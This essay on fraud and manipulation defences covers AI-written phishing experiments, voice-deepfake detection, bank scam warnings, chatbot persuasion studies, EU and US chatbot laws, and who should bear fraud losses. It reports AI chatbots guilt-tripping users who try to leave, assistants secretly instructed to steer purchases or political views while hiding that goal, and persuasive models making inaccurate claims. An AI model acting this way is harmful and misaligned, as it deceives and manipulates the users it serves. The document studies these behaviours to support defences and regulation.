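Reporting can work even if few employees do it. In the campaigns that Hydari and colleagues studied, employees reported only 5.6% of the emails. If each recipient independently has a 5.6% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is 68% when the criminal writes to 20 employees and over 99.9% when he writes to 200. Reporting is therefore a good defence against mass attacks, but a poor one against a message to a single accountant. Somebody also has to receive the report and act on it before an employee clicks.

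Reporting seems to be a habit. Employees who had reported one simulated email reported the next one 43% of the time, compared with 4% for those who had not. As with clicking, this partly reflects stable differences between people. The NCSC recommends a clear way to report, useful feedback and a culture without blame. Avoiding blame matters especially after a mistake, because an employee who fears dismissal may spend an hour hoping that nothing will happen while the bank loses time it could have used to recall the money.

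### Phishing emails written by AI

Most of the training studies used standard templates. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) worked with a German university that has 7,741 staff to test messages that a language model tailored to each recipient. Their software searched the web for each email address, summarised what it found about the person and wrote a message to match. It used only open-weight models on the researchers' own computers, so no developer could monitor its use.

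| Type of email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Tailored by AI | 10.0% |
| Tailored by a researcher | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by people | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that tailoring by AI nearly triples the click rate. The true effect is probably smaller, because only staff with information online received tailored emails, while most recipients of generic emails had none. Among staff with information online, about 7% clicked on the generic AI email and 5% on the generic human one. Compared with those rates, tailoring raised the click rate by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2.

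More information about a person did not make the attack more effective. Staff with the most online material clicked on 6.3% of the tailored emails, against more than 12% for those with less. The researchers found that when the models had more material, they paraphrased it and drifted away from the facts that would have made a message convincing. Stronger models may not have this weakness, but the result suggests that an employer gains little by trimming a long public profile to a medium one.

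The university runs phishing training regularly and had warned its staff a week before the first emails, so a real attack might succeed more often. Its spam filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails. The researchers note that a filter could have caught the emails by the senders' names once the pattern was known, and staff reports are one way to discover such a pattern.

The hand-written emails did much better than the AI ones, though only 99 people received them. An experienced phishing researcher spent seven minutes writing each one, or about half an hour per click. The AI emails cost about three cents each, or about 30 cents per click, which makes them more attractive to a criminal with thousands of addresses.

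In a much smaller experiment, AI matched human experts. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) have now published this experiment, the source of the 54% click rates given earlier, as *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*. They divided 101 people into four groups of about 25, so the true rate for AI emails could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. A fourth group received AI emails that a person had improved, and 56% clicked, so human help added almost nothing. The large gap between 54% and the German university's 10% suggests that click rates depend heavily on who receives the emails and what they expect, so neither figure is a good forecast for another organisation.

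Personal details can also backfire. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, showed 180 American workers simulated phishing emails with four levels of detail, from the name of their workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. With each extra level, the odds that people said they would click rose by 28%, but wrong or vague details made them suspicious. The participants knew that the emails were fake, so their answers are weak evidence of how people treat real emails. As the emails became more personal, people who would not have clicked became more likely to delete them and less likely to report them, which is worrying for employers that rely on reporting.

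### Telling a fake voice or face from a real one

People have become more suspicious of recorded voices since 2021 without getting better at detecting fakes, although much advice about AI scams assumes that a careful person can hear or see the difference. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports on an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements about short recordings, half of them real and half of them fakes from 138 speech systems. Players identified 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9% in a similar game in 2021, but they recognised only 64.1% of the real voices, down from 72.7%.

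The comparison between the two years has weaknesses. The players were volunteers, the 2026 game used many more systems, and at least some of the real recordings were new. The game also played difficult fakes more often. On the other hand, the overall figure for fakes includes many older systems. Players caught only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services, which are easy for criminals to use. They improved a little with practice, from 67% accuracy in the first five rounds to 71% after 15, but the game showed them the right answer every time, which doesn't happen with real phone calls.

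Cloned voices are even harder to spot. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 speakers with a commercial service. They played pairs of clips to about 300 listeners and asked whether both came from the same person, without mentioning AI. When one clip was real and the other was its clone, listeners said they were the same person about 80% of the time. This is apparently the figure that Bengio and colleagues cite. A second group, who knew that some voices were artificial, correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. The listeners didn't know any of the speakers. They might do better with a familiar voice, but the codeword experiment, in which people knew the speaker, gives little reason to expect it.

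Warnings may not help much either. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the artificial parts of 20 recordings. They told some participants that a malicious actor was targeting the platform, and others that they were evaluating a promising new technology. The framing had no clear effect on accuracy, and both groups did worse than chance at detecting fully synthetic speech. Listeners also did worse than chance in the small study by Bhatti and colleagues, and 41% of them had taken part in a security awareness programme.

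Barrington and colleagues describe studies in which people could not tell AI-generated portraits from real ones and did only slightly better than chance with videos of people talking. They did much better with fake speeches by politicians, whom most viewers had often seen before. Müller and Choong report an average accuracy of 55.5% across 56 studies of every kind of deepfake.

Even 71% accuracy is less useful than it sounds, because most calls are genuine. Suppose one call in 1,000 uses a fake voice and a listener performs as well as the players in the 2026 game. Out of 10,000 calls, ten are fake and she catches about seven. But she also mistakes 35.9% of the 9,990 real ones, or nearly 3,600, for fakes. When she decides a voice is fake, she has about a 0.2% chance of being right.

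| Share of calls that are fake | Chance that a call is fake if a listener says so | Chance that it is fake if a detector with 94.5% accuracy says so |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 18% | 66% |
| 1 in 2 | 66% | 94.5% |

The last column uses the overall accuracy of the software that Müller and Choong ran alongside the players, and assumes the software is equally accurate on real and fake voices. Its accuracy was more than 20 percentage points higher than people's, but if a phone company used it on every call and one call in 1,000 were fake, it would still flag about 58 genuine calls for each fake it caught. Its accuracy fell to about 84% on two families of speech systems, one of which includes many popular open models, and such detectors often do worse on systems that are new to them.

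The lower rows of the table describe calls that are already suspicious for some other reason, such as a sudden demand for bail money in cash. The caller's request is often better evidence than his voice. If a listener suspects that a call from her daughter is fake, ringing her back takes a minute, while just hanging up would be a terrible mistake if the daughter really were in trouble. Doubt about a voice is reason enough to check, but checking is worthwhile even without it, since nearly four in ten commercial fakes sounded real to the players.

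### Warnings, and scammers who prepare people for them

A warning on a payment screen reaches the customer at the right moment, but she also sees hundreds of irrelevant ones. If one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent and she makes 200 payments a year, a bank that warns her every time will show her a relevant warning about once in 50 years. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud* describes how muscle memory and mental fatigue make warnings less effective, and suggests that British banks reserve them for risky payments.

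For example, suppose that a bank warns only about the riskiest 1% of payments, and that these include 60% of frauds. One warning in 167 would then concern an actual fraud, and the average customer would see two warnings a year instead of 200. But 40% of frauds would carry no warning, and customers might take the lack of a warning as approval.

In a survey reported in Finextra's *Banks scam warnings failing to stop their customers taking risks*, only 33% of British adults said they read their bank's fraud warnings before paying. As with the passkey survey, the true share may be lower. Three-quarters doubted that delaying some payments for up to 72 hours would prevent fraud, so banks may have to impose delays on customers who don't think they work.

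People can respond well to a warning that is rare and hard to miss. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) tested spoken alerts about scam calls with blind and sighted people on their own phones and found that participants heeded them. But the calls came from an unremarkable number, so the study does not show whether people would heed an alert that contradicted a familiar name on the screen.

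Browser warnings are easier to heed than bank warnings. A browser that blocks a suspected phishing page usually interrupts someone who has no attachment to the site, has nobody urging her on, and loses nothing by closing the page. The victim of a romance or investment scam may have known the scammer for weeks by the time her bank warns her, and heeding the warning would mean accepting that the relationship or the profit never existed.

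Researchers are testing better designs for banking apps. Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023) ran an online experiment with warnings and more prominent prompts inside a mobile banking app. A trial registered as *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App* was designed to compare general advice, advice about particular scams and a visual warning just before the customer confirms a payment. Experiments like these can show which warnings people notice and understand. But participants in an online experiment do not normally have someone they trust on the phone telling them to ignore the screen, so the results will probably overstate how well the warnings work for customers who do.

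Such coaching is now a recognised part of many scams. *Would I lie to you?* (2026), from the Australian bank ANZ, warns of criminals who spend days or weeks preparing customers to lie to the bank's staff, with scripts and cover stories for the questions staff will ask. American banks have a similar problem. The ABA Banking Journal reports that bank representatives told the Government Accountability Office, which audits public programmes for Congress, that customers often ignore scam warnings until it is too late. They also said it was difficult to stop customers from paying even after a warning.

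Coaching defeats a bank's warnings because scammers can read them as easily as customers can. If a scammer tells a customer in advance that the bank will ask whether someone is pressuring her, and that she should say no, he seems more credible when the bank asks. Sterner wording won't solve this. The bank could instead name the trick, for example by saying that anyone who tells a customer how to answer the bank is a criminal. This seems worth trying, though scammers would soon prepare people for it as well.

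Banks could find out which wording works by varying it at random among real customers and counting how many frauds each version prevents. Fraud is rare, so the test would have to be large. At one fraud in 10,000 payments, a bank would need about ten million payments under each version to observe 1,000 frauds. It would also have to follow the payments for months, because coached victims are often slow to report the fraud.

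Questioning a customer can also be useful even if it does not make her reconsider the payment. If her answer sounds rehearsed or conflicts with what the bank knows about the receiving account, staff can hold the payment and investigate.

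## Manipulation by persuasion and by chatbots, where there is no payment to stop

Most of the measures described so far stop a call, a login or a payment, but manipulation often involves none of these. Opinions and habits form over many conversations, so there may be no single act to block. The target is often the user, who opened a chatbot to talk or shop and may not want protection from it. Changing people's minds is also legitimate in itself. A doctor who talks a reluctant patient into a vaccination influences her on purpose, and she may be better off for it.

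A bank gains little from a scam it fails to stop, but a company that runs a companion app or a shopping assistant may profit from the manipulation it is best placed to prevent.

### A working test

Bengio and colleagues define manipulation by the target's lack of full awareness. An assessor who has to judge a particular product needs narrower questions:

- Deception: does the influence depend on a false belief about the facts, about who is speaking or about what the speaker wants?
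- Exploiting a weakness: does it work because the target is lonely, grieving, unwell or very young, whether or not the choice is good for her?
- Bypassing deliberation: does it work by keeping her from weighing reasons, for example through guilt or hurry?

One "yes" answer is reason to look more closely, and influence that gets three is hard to defend. Effectiveness isn't evidence of manipulation, since an honest argument may persuade nearly everyone. Another useful test is whether the influence would still work if the target knew exactly what the system was doing and why. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) draws on earlier work to argue that covert influence is objectionable because it conceals its purpose.

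| Case | Deception | Exploiting a weakness | Bypassing deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political bot network posing as local residents | Yes, about who is speaking and how many agree | Not necessarily | Partly, if numbers take the place of reasons |
| Companion chatbot that discourages leaving | Yes, if it claims to have feelings | Yes, if the user is lonely or a child | Yes, through guilt or curiosity at the goodbye |
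| Shopping assistant paid to steer | Yes, if it hides the payment | Usually not | Partly, if it discourages comparison |

Covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). One operator could run 500 accounts that pose as residents worried about a local tax. Even if every argument they made were accurate, the network would deceive readers about how many of their neighbours agree, and people reasonably treat their neighbours' agreement as evidence.

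Companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support from a chatbot. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, a language model playing the user exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said it was leaving. On five of the apps, an average of 37% of replies pressed the user to stay, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some appealed to guilt, some hinted at news the user would miss, and some described grabbing the user by the arm. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no such replies.

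The researchers then tried such replies on 1,161 adults who had just spent 15 minutes with a chatbot. After a plain goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average. When the chatbot said it had one more thing to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment, helped explain the extra engagement across the tactics. In a sample of those who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. This is good evidence that the tactics bypass deliberation, but weak evidence of harm, because losing a minute and a half is trivial and the participants had no relationship with the chatbot. A lonely person who gets such replies every night might lose much more.

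In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied shopping assistants by asking 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With a search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade, the share rose to 61.2%, and only 22% of those participants noticed any bias.

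It is less clear whether these shoppers lost anything. They were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. But the same steering could cost people much more if the product were a loan or an insurance policy.

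### How AI persuades

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) was the largest study of AI persuasion when it appeared. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 AI models and rated the statement again. The models argued for set positions on 707 issues, and the chats lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, opinion moved 9.4 points further than in a control group. When the researchers followed up on one model after a month, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

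They also tested what makes a model more persuasive.

| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Open-weight model sends the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most | 2.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a plain instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
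| Personalising the argument | 0.4 |

Personalisation added little, even when the models had the person's starting opinion, her reasons for it, and her age and politics. Training mattered more. In the most successful method, the system drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised a small open-weight model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign could therefore build a persuasive system without help from a leading developer.

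The models persuaded mainly by supplying information, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Of the 466,769 claims that were fact-checked, 81% were rated accurate, but accuracy fell as persuasion rose. The newer GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time when instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, with 22 claims per chat, 30% of them inaccurate. Yet telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of producing so many claims. Few people can check 22 claims in nine minutes, so a large amount of mostly true information may bypass deliberation without any intent to deceive.

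In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders over 18,978 conversations. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions and had researched the issues in advance. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real charity donations. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every model it tested on immigration outdid a human advocate, but the advocate appeared in a video of at most a minute and could not answer objections.

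All of these participants had a conversation that someone else had set up to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers gave 3,160 American voters a general assistant and let them get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the person's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary). A single openly persuasive conversation, given to another group at the end, moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a proposal for $1,500 a month, the effects would be about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

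The main obstacle was a lack of openings to bring up basic income. Participants were paid for at least ten conversations a week, but on average only two or three in the whole period mentioned it. Four in ten participants never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Lack of exposure is only part of the explanation, because even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, they moved by about 0.057, still a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is evidently much weaker than a sustained argument.

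The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. If 40% of that effect remained after a month, as in the British experiments, it would still be about four times the stealth effect. The stealth result is reassuring about hidden political messages in general assistants, at least for this one issue. It is less reassuring about shopping assistants, because everyone who opens one wants to discuss what to buy. Companion chatbots also have a regular opportunity for manipulation when users say goodbye, which happened in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of records that De Freitas and colleagues examined.

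### Changing the system

The book experiment can be used to compare changing a chatbot with informing its users. When the chatbot was instructed to persuade, it raised the choice of sponsored books 41 percentage points above the 20% expected by chance. A chatbot that only placed those books first raised it by 7 points, so removing the instruction would remove about 83% of the steering. Keeping the instruction but giving participants a warning and "Sponsored" labels reduced the steering by about 14%, a difference that chance could explain.

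| Measure | What the target has to do | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer does not train or instruct the system to persuade or prolong use | Nothing | 0 | Large effect on shopping, smaller on political chats |
| Developer removes manipulative features | Nothing | 0 | Large effect on how long people stay after a goodbye |
| Developer tests for manipulation before release | Nothing | 0 | Feasible, but only helps if the developer acts on the results |
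| Platform removes networks of fake accounts | Nothing | 0 | Effect on opinion hard to measure |
| Limits on personal data in persuasive chats | Nothing | 0 | Probably a small effect |
| Daily time limit that a child cannot lift | Accept the stop | 2 | Too new to judge |
| Notice of the system's persuasive purpose | Read it and discount what follows | 3 | Halved persuasion in one experiment, little effect in another |
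| Label saying that AI wrote the message | Read it and discount the message | 3 | No effect on opinion in two large experiments |
| Media-literacy lesson or advance warning | Remember it and recognise the tactic | 4 | One borderline positive result |

The design choices at the top correspond to elimination, because the developer either leaves the manipulation out or removes it. They reduce persuasion without ending it. The small open-weight model moved opinion by 6 points before anyone trained it to persuade, though it was told to argue. A developer could also make replies shorter and slower. Judging by the contest with the debaters, that would cut persuasion by about 30%, but it would irritate users who want full answers quickly.

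Customers lose nothing useful when a firm removes manipulative farewells from its chatbot. Firms already have some commercial reason to remove the needy and coercive ones, because De Freitas and colleagues found that these did most to make people say they would leave the app or criticise it. Firms have less reason to remove farewells hinting that the chatbot has more news to share, which kept people in the conversation longest and provoked little anger.

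An auditor could repeat the farewell test cheaply. If none of 200 replies is manipulative, the true rate is probably below 1.5%. The test would also need long conversation histories, since four messages can't show how a chatbot treats someone after six months. For political persuasion, a developer could compare each new version with the last on the same issues. The two versions of GPT-4o were of similar size but differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, so ordinary updates can change it substantially, perhaps without anyone intending it.

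Platform action comes next because it deals with manipulation that someone has already set up. A platform can remove 500 accounts that one operator runs under false names without judging the opinions they post. The influence this prevents is hard to measure, because the operator may return with new accounts and the effect of the old ones is unknown.

Limits on targeting are popular, but if personalisation adds 0.4 points to an effect of about 9, banning it would reduce persuasion by only about 5%. This estimate leaves out the use of personal data to choose whom to approach, because the experiments assigned people to conversations at random. A lender that seeks out people in debt, or a companion app that advertises to the bereaved, exploits a weakness before the conversation begins. Limits on that kind of targeting may be much more effective.

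### Labels, lessons and advance warnings

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which messages about public policy shifted opinion by 9.7 percentage points on average. The shift did not differ significantly between messages labeled as written by AI, messages labeled as written by a person and messages that had no label. Of the participants who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, so disbelief does not explain the result.

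Earlier results were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes experiments in which people liked a message less, or rated it as less persuasive, when they thought AI had written it. People can rate a message poorly and still change their opinion, which may explain part of the disagreement. In another experiment, people were more willing to follow legal advice from AI than from a lawyer until they learned the source, so a label may matter more when people are choosing an adviser.

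In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared two kinds of notice by having 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for one side. Opinion moved by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice, and by 13.1 with a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. The label added almost no information, because at least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to AI. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. Their opinions moved by only 6.3 points.

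This makes a notice of purpose the most promising measure at grade 3, but the book experiment suggests that it won't always work. Its shoppers also knew that the chatbot would promote certain products, and more than half still chose one. They may not have minded, since a sponsored book can still be good. The political notice also revealed an order to conceal, which probably aroused more suspicion than the word "Sponsored". Both notices depend on the honesty of whoever runs the chatbot, so they are no use against a covert bot network.

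Training can make people a little harder for an AI to persuade. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants played the part of a language model being trained, to learn how such systems work. Afterwards, the odds that an AI persuaded them were 42% lower than in the control group (odds ratio 0.58), though the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

The value of an advance warning also depends on how long its effect lasts. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed their notice immediately before the chat, so their result can't be applied to a warning read a month earlier. They add that even a notice shown every time may lose force as people get used to it. To measure how long a warning works, researchers could warn people once and then expose randomly chosen groups to the same persuasive chatbot after a day, a month or six months. A school or regulator should ask for such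 figures before relying on a single lesson, particularly since part of the persuasion can last for at least a month.

### What the law required in December 2026

European law uses both approaches. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's decisions in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It also bans harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the compliance site Agent Liability EU. They closely resemble the working test, but they also require significant harm. A farewell that delays someone by a minute, or a nudge towards a different novel, would probably not cause enough harm to be banned. Dependence that builds up over months might, but a regulator would have to show that the chatbot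 caused it.

Article 50 mainly requires disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Providers must also mark synthetic content in machine-readable form, as with the watermarks discussed earlier. In July the EU amended the Act to give systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), and that date has now passed. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, puts the maximum fine for breaching Article 50 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It also reports that the amendment banned systems designed to produce sexual images of children or intimate images without consent, but these bans do not concern persuasion.

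American states first required notices and have since moved towards design rules. About a dozen had companion-chatbot laws by mid-2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). The table shows the EU provisions and the main state laws.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Changes the system or informs the person? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Changes the system, but only where significant harm is likely |
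| EU AI Act, Article 50 | In force | Informs the person; marking also informs other systems |
| California SB 243 | In force | Mostly informs; also requires a protocol for self-harm |
| New York's 2025 companion law | In force | Mostly informs; also requires a protocol for self-harm |
| California SB 1119 | Signed; main duties start 1 July 2027 | Changes the system for children |
| New York S. 9051-B | Signed; starts 1 January 2027 | Changes the system for children |
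| Washington HB 2225 | Passed; starts 1 January 2027 | Informs everyone; changes the system for children |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Passed; starts 1 January 2027 | Informs the person; changes the system for children |

SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) requires that children be reminded at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. SB 1119 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) requires operators to assess the risks to children before releasing a chatbot, reduce them, and submit to independent audits. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from discouraging breaks, claiming to have emotions, flattering children excessively or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support. By default, a child gets one hour per session and two hours a day, with no push notifications, and only a parent can change these settings.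 SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's reminders for children. If the deletion takes effect in January, as is usual for California laws, the reminders will lapse six months before their replacement begins.

New York's law bars operators from offering minors a dozen "unsafe" features. According to the text of the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), these include claims to be human, emotional appeals, flattery, encouragement of secrecy, and the use of personal matters the child disclosed more than 12 hours earlier. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Washington requires operators to prevent techniques that prolong a child's emotional relationship with a chatbot, according to Hunton, a law firm. Oregon's law covers simulated romance and emotional dependence, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*.

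These state laws leave most of the three test cases uncovered. Adults who use companion chatbots get little more than notices and a protocol for responding to self-harm, although a lonely adult may be as easy to exploit as a teenager. New York exempts chatbots that only provide information about a business's products, so a shop's chatbot could keep steering its customers. The operators of covert bot networks will ignore any duty to identify their bots. Other laws may fill some of the gaps. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under general consumer protection law, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

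### The free-speech objection

Rules that act on an AI system before anyone speaks to it could also suppress legitimate speech. The persuasive ability that makes AI dangerous in a dishonest campaign also lets it correct mistaken beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. A model trained never to change anyone's mind could not correct these beliefs. Somebody would have to decide which arguments count as manipulation, and a government or an AI company could use that power against its opponents.

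Vague rules add to the danger, because a cautious company will remove more than the law requires. Levy quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who asks where New York's law draws the line between ordinary responsiveness and prohibited behaviour. The ban on flattery might deter a company from letting its tutoring program praise a good essay. The Business Council of New York State similarly complained that an earlier version of the law covered homework tools and research assistants. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2025 because it might in effect have banned children from using chatbots, according to DLA Piper (2025). Age checks also affect adults, who may have to prove their age to use an unrestricted chatbot.

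The best reply is that a rule can regulate the method without restricting the opinion. Under a ban on posing as 500 residents, anyone can still oppose the tax, and a chatbot that may not plead with a child to stay can still discuss any subject with her. This reply works well for false identities, hidden payments and manipulative farewells, because an auditor can describe them without mentioning a point of view. It works less well for New York's ban on outputs framed as the chatbot's "personal opinions", which restricts more of what the chatbot may say. Narrower drafting can also win over some opponents. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported SB 1119, though a company's support may also mean that compliance will cost it little.

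Disclosure is the usual alternative to restricting speech, but AI labels often fail. This supports design rules for companion and shopping chatbots, where the steering is strong and the loss to public debate is small. In open political argument, however, a notice of purpose halved the persuasive effect without stopping anyone from speaking, and hidden persuasion in a general assistant had very little effect. Strict upstream limits on political persuasion would therefore restrict the most valuable speech for a modest gain. Requiring political chatbots to disclose who is behind them and their purpose, and removing fake accounts, seems better, even though a notice ranks low here because it relies on the target's vigilance.

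Disclosing a chatbot's instructions would also hurt honest campaigns. People who read the instructions judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it. A health service that used a chatbot to promote vaccination might meet the same suspicion. But the notice in that experiment also revealed that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its goal, and a campaign that gave no such instruction might lose less trust.

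## How to decide who should carry the burden

Most frauds pass through several firms that could have stopped them. In the Florida case, the voice-cloning company, the phone network and the bank each had a chance before Sharon Brightwell handed over her money, but she alone bore the loss. A regulator who wants to change that must decide who has to try to prevent the harm and who pays when prevention fails, and these can be different parties.

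### Five questions

For any given harm, a regulator, auditor or company can ask:

1. **Who can see it?** A firm can't act on a fraud that looks like ordinary business from where it sits. This question produces the list of candidates for prevention.
2. **Who can stop it most cheaply?** The cost includes honest customers' time and delayed payments as well as software and staff. The cheapest candidate should normally have the duty to prevent the harm.
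3. **Who profits from the activity?** A firm that earns money from the advertisement, the payment or the conversation may do too little unless the law makes it pay. Profit is no proof of fault, but it is a reason not to rely on voluntary promises.
4. **Who can spread the loss?** A bank can divide £5,000 among a million customers, while a pensioner may never recover from losing it. The answer helps to decide who pays for the frauds that nobody stopped.
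5. **Whose mistakes are predictable?** An employer can expect some of its staff to click on a good phishing email every month, and can plan for it. No single employee can know in advance which day she will be the one.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The second question comes from the law of accidents. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should try to minimise the cost of accidents plus the cost of avoiding them. It can do so by placing the loss on the cheapest cost avoider, the party able to prevent the harm at the lowest total cost.

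American courts often used a different test, named after the judge Learned Hand, under which a party is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the expected loss it would have prevented. The court has to estimate both figures. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed an easier task in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972). The court only has to decide which party is better placed to compare the two costs and act on the result. That party then has to pay for the harm and decides which precautions are worth taking.

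Suppose a bank has a million customers whose time is worth £10 an hour, and scammers take £5,000 from each of 1,000 of them a year, or £5 million in total. All these numbers are invented.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost of the precaution | Fraud losses that remain | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody does anything | £0 | £5m | £5m |
| Every customer spends ten seconds a day looking out for scams, which prevents a fifth of losses | £10m | £4m | £14m |
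| Bank checks risky payments, which prevents half | £1.25m | £2.5m | £3.75m |
| Customers answer a half-minute question before the riskiest 1% of payments, which prevents a tenth | £0.17m | £4.5m | £4.67m |
| Bank's check and customers' questions together, if independent | £1.42m | £2.25m | £3.67m |

General vigilance that takes ten seconds a day adds up to an hour a year for each customer. That time is worth ten times what the vigilance saves, so it would be worthwhile only if it took each customer less than six minutes a year. The bank can clearly prevent the losses at lower cost than its customers can. The best arrangement still leaves customers a small job, two questions a year that take a minute altogether.

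The bank's check costs it £1 million to run, and the other £0.25 million is the inconvenience to 50,000 honest customers whose payments it delays. If customers bear the fraud losses, the bank would spend £1 million and save nothing, so it has little reason to introduce the check. If the bank has to refund victims, it saves £2.5 million, but customers still bear the cost of the delays. Suppose a stricter setting would prevent another £0.2 million of fraud but cost honest customers another £0.5 million in delays. A liable bank would gain by adopting it, but its customers as a whole would lose. A regulator that makes banks liable should therefore also monitor their false alarms.

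The economist Mario Rizzo doubted that courts could identify which party could avoid a loss at lower cost. According to the summary in *The Economics of Strict Liability*, he argued that technology changes too fast and social costs are too hard to measure. He still preferred strict liability to negligence because it is more certain. His doubt has some force when two firms have similar costs, such as a sending and a receiving bank, but less when the alternative is to rely on the attention of a million people.

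### Why people ignore security advice

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, made a similar calculation for the United States in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009). The paper put phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. At the minimum wage, advice that took more than 2.6 minutes a year to follow would cost people more than phishing did, even if it worked perfectly. If everyone spent a minute a day checking web addresses, their time would be worth $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage, about 265 times the losses. Herley concluded that people who ignore such advice are behaving rationally. Each tip may be useful, but those who write the tips don't account for the limited effort people can give.

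That conclusion fits today's scams less well. Herley assumed that banks absorbed nearly all the losses, so customers had almost nothing to gain from care, but the victim of an APP scam may lose her own money. The losses are also far larger. Internet fraud reported to the FBI came to $17.7 billion in 2025. At Herley's prices, a minute of vigilance a day could now pay for itself, but only if it prevented about 90% of that fraud, and nothing in the training experiments suggests that it could.

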